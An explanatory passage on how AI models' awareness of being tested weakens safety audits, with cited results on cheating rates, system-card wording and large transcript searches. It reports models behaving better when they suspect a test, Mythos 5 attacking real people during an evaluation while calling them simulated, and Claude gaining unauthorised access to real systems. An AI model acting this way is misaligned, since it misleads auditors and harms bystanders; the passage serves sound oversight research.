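Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance that 1,000 test conversations reveal nothing is about 1 in 23,000. But if it recognises 96% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only 40 conversations can reveal the problem, and the chance of finding nothing rises to 67%.

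The 96% comes from a real test reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. My calculation assumes the worst case, in which a model changes its behavior whenever it suspects a test, but such a model may still behave as usual.

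Some evidence suggests that suspicion of being tested can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to a test prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single test environment, and peralice calls the work "very tentative".

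Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially the other way.

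Auditors therefore need to know how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, and in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect this awareness from a model's internal workings. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the evidence linked the awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Reading the model's answers isn't enough to find out, because a model may not mention that it suspects a test. Anthropic acknowledges that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always put such awareness into words.

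Test awareness casts less doubt on an audit that finds a flaw than on one that finds none. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In later replications, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

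### How developers word a clean result

AI developers publish their test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a typical negative finding about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This describes the result of a search, so it can be true even if such a jailbreak exists. How strongly it suggests that none exists depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

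Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further and concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model's aims or behaviour conflict with what its developers intended. For misalignment limited to certain contexts, the report claims only that the expected harm is low.

The "very unlikely" conclusion rests on four arguments, about earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent the arguments are, just as the value of repeated scans depends on whether they miss the same flaws. One limitation the report lists is that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

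Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a more informative negative finding. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and found three. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found the same four cases and no others as serious.

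Readers can see what this search covered, how it worked and what the earlier search had missed. The four known cases also provide a weak test of recall, because a scan that finds only half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, so Claude never reviewed transcripts in which the scan found none.
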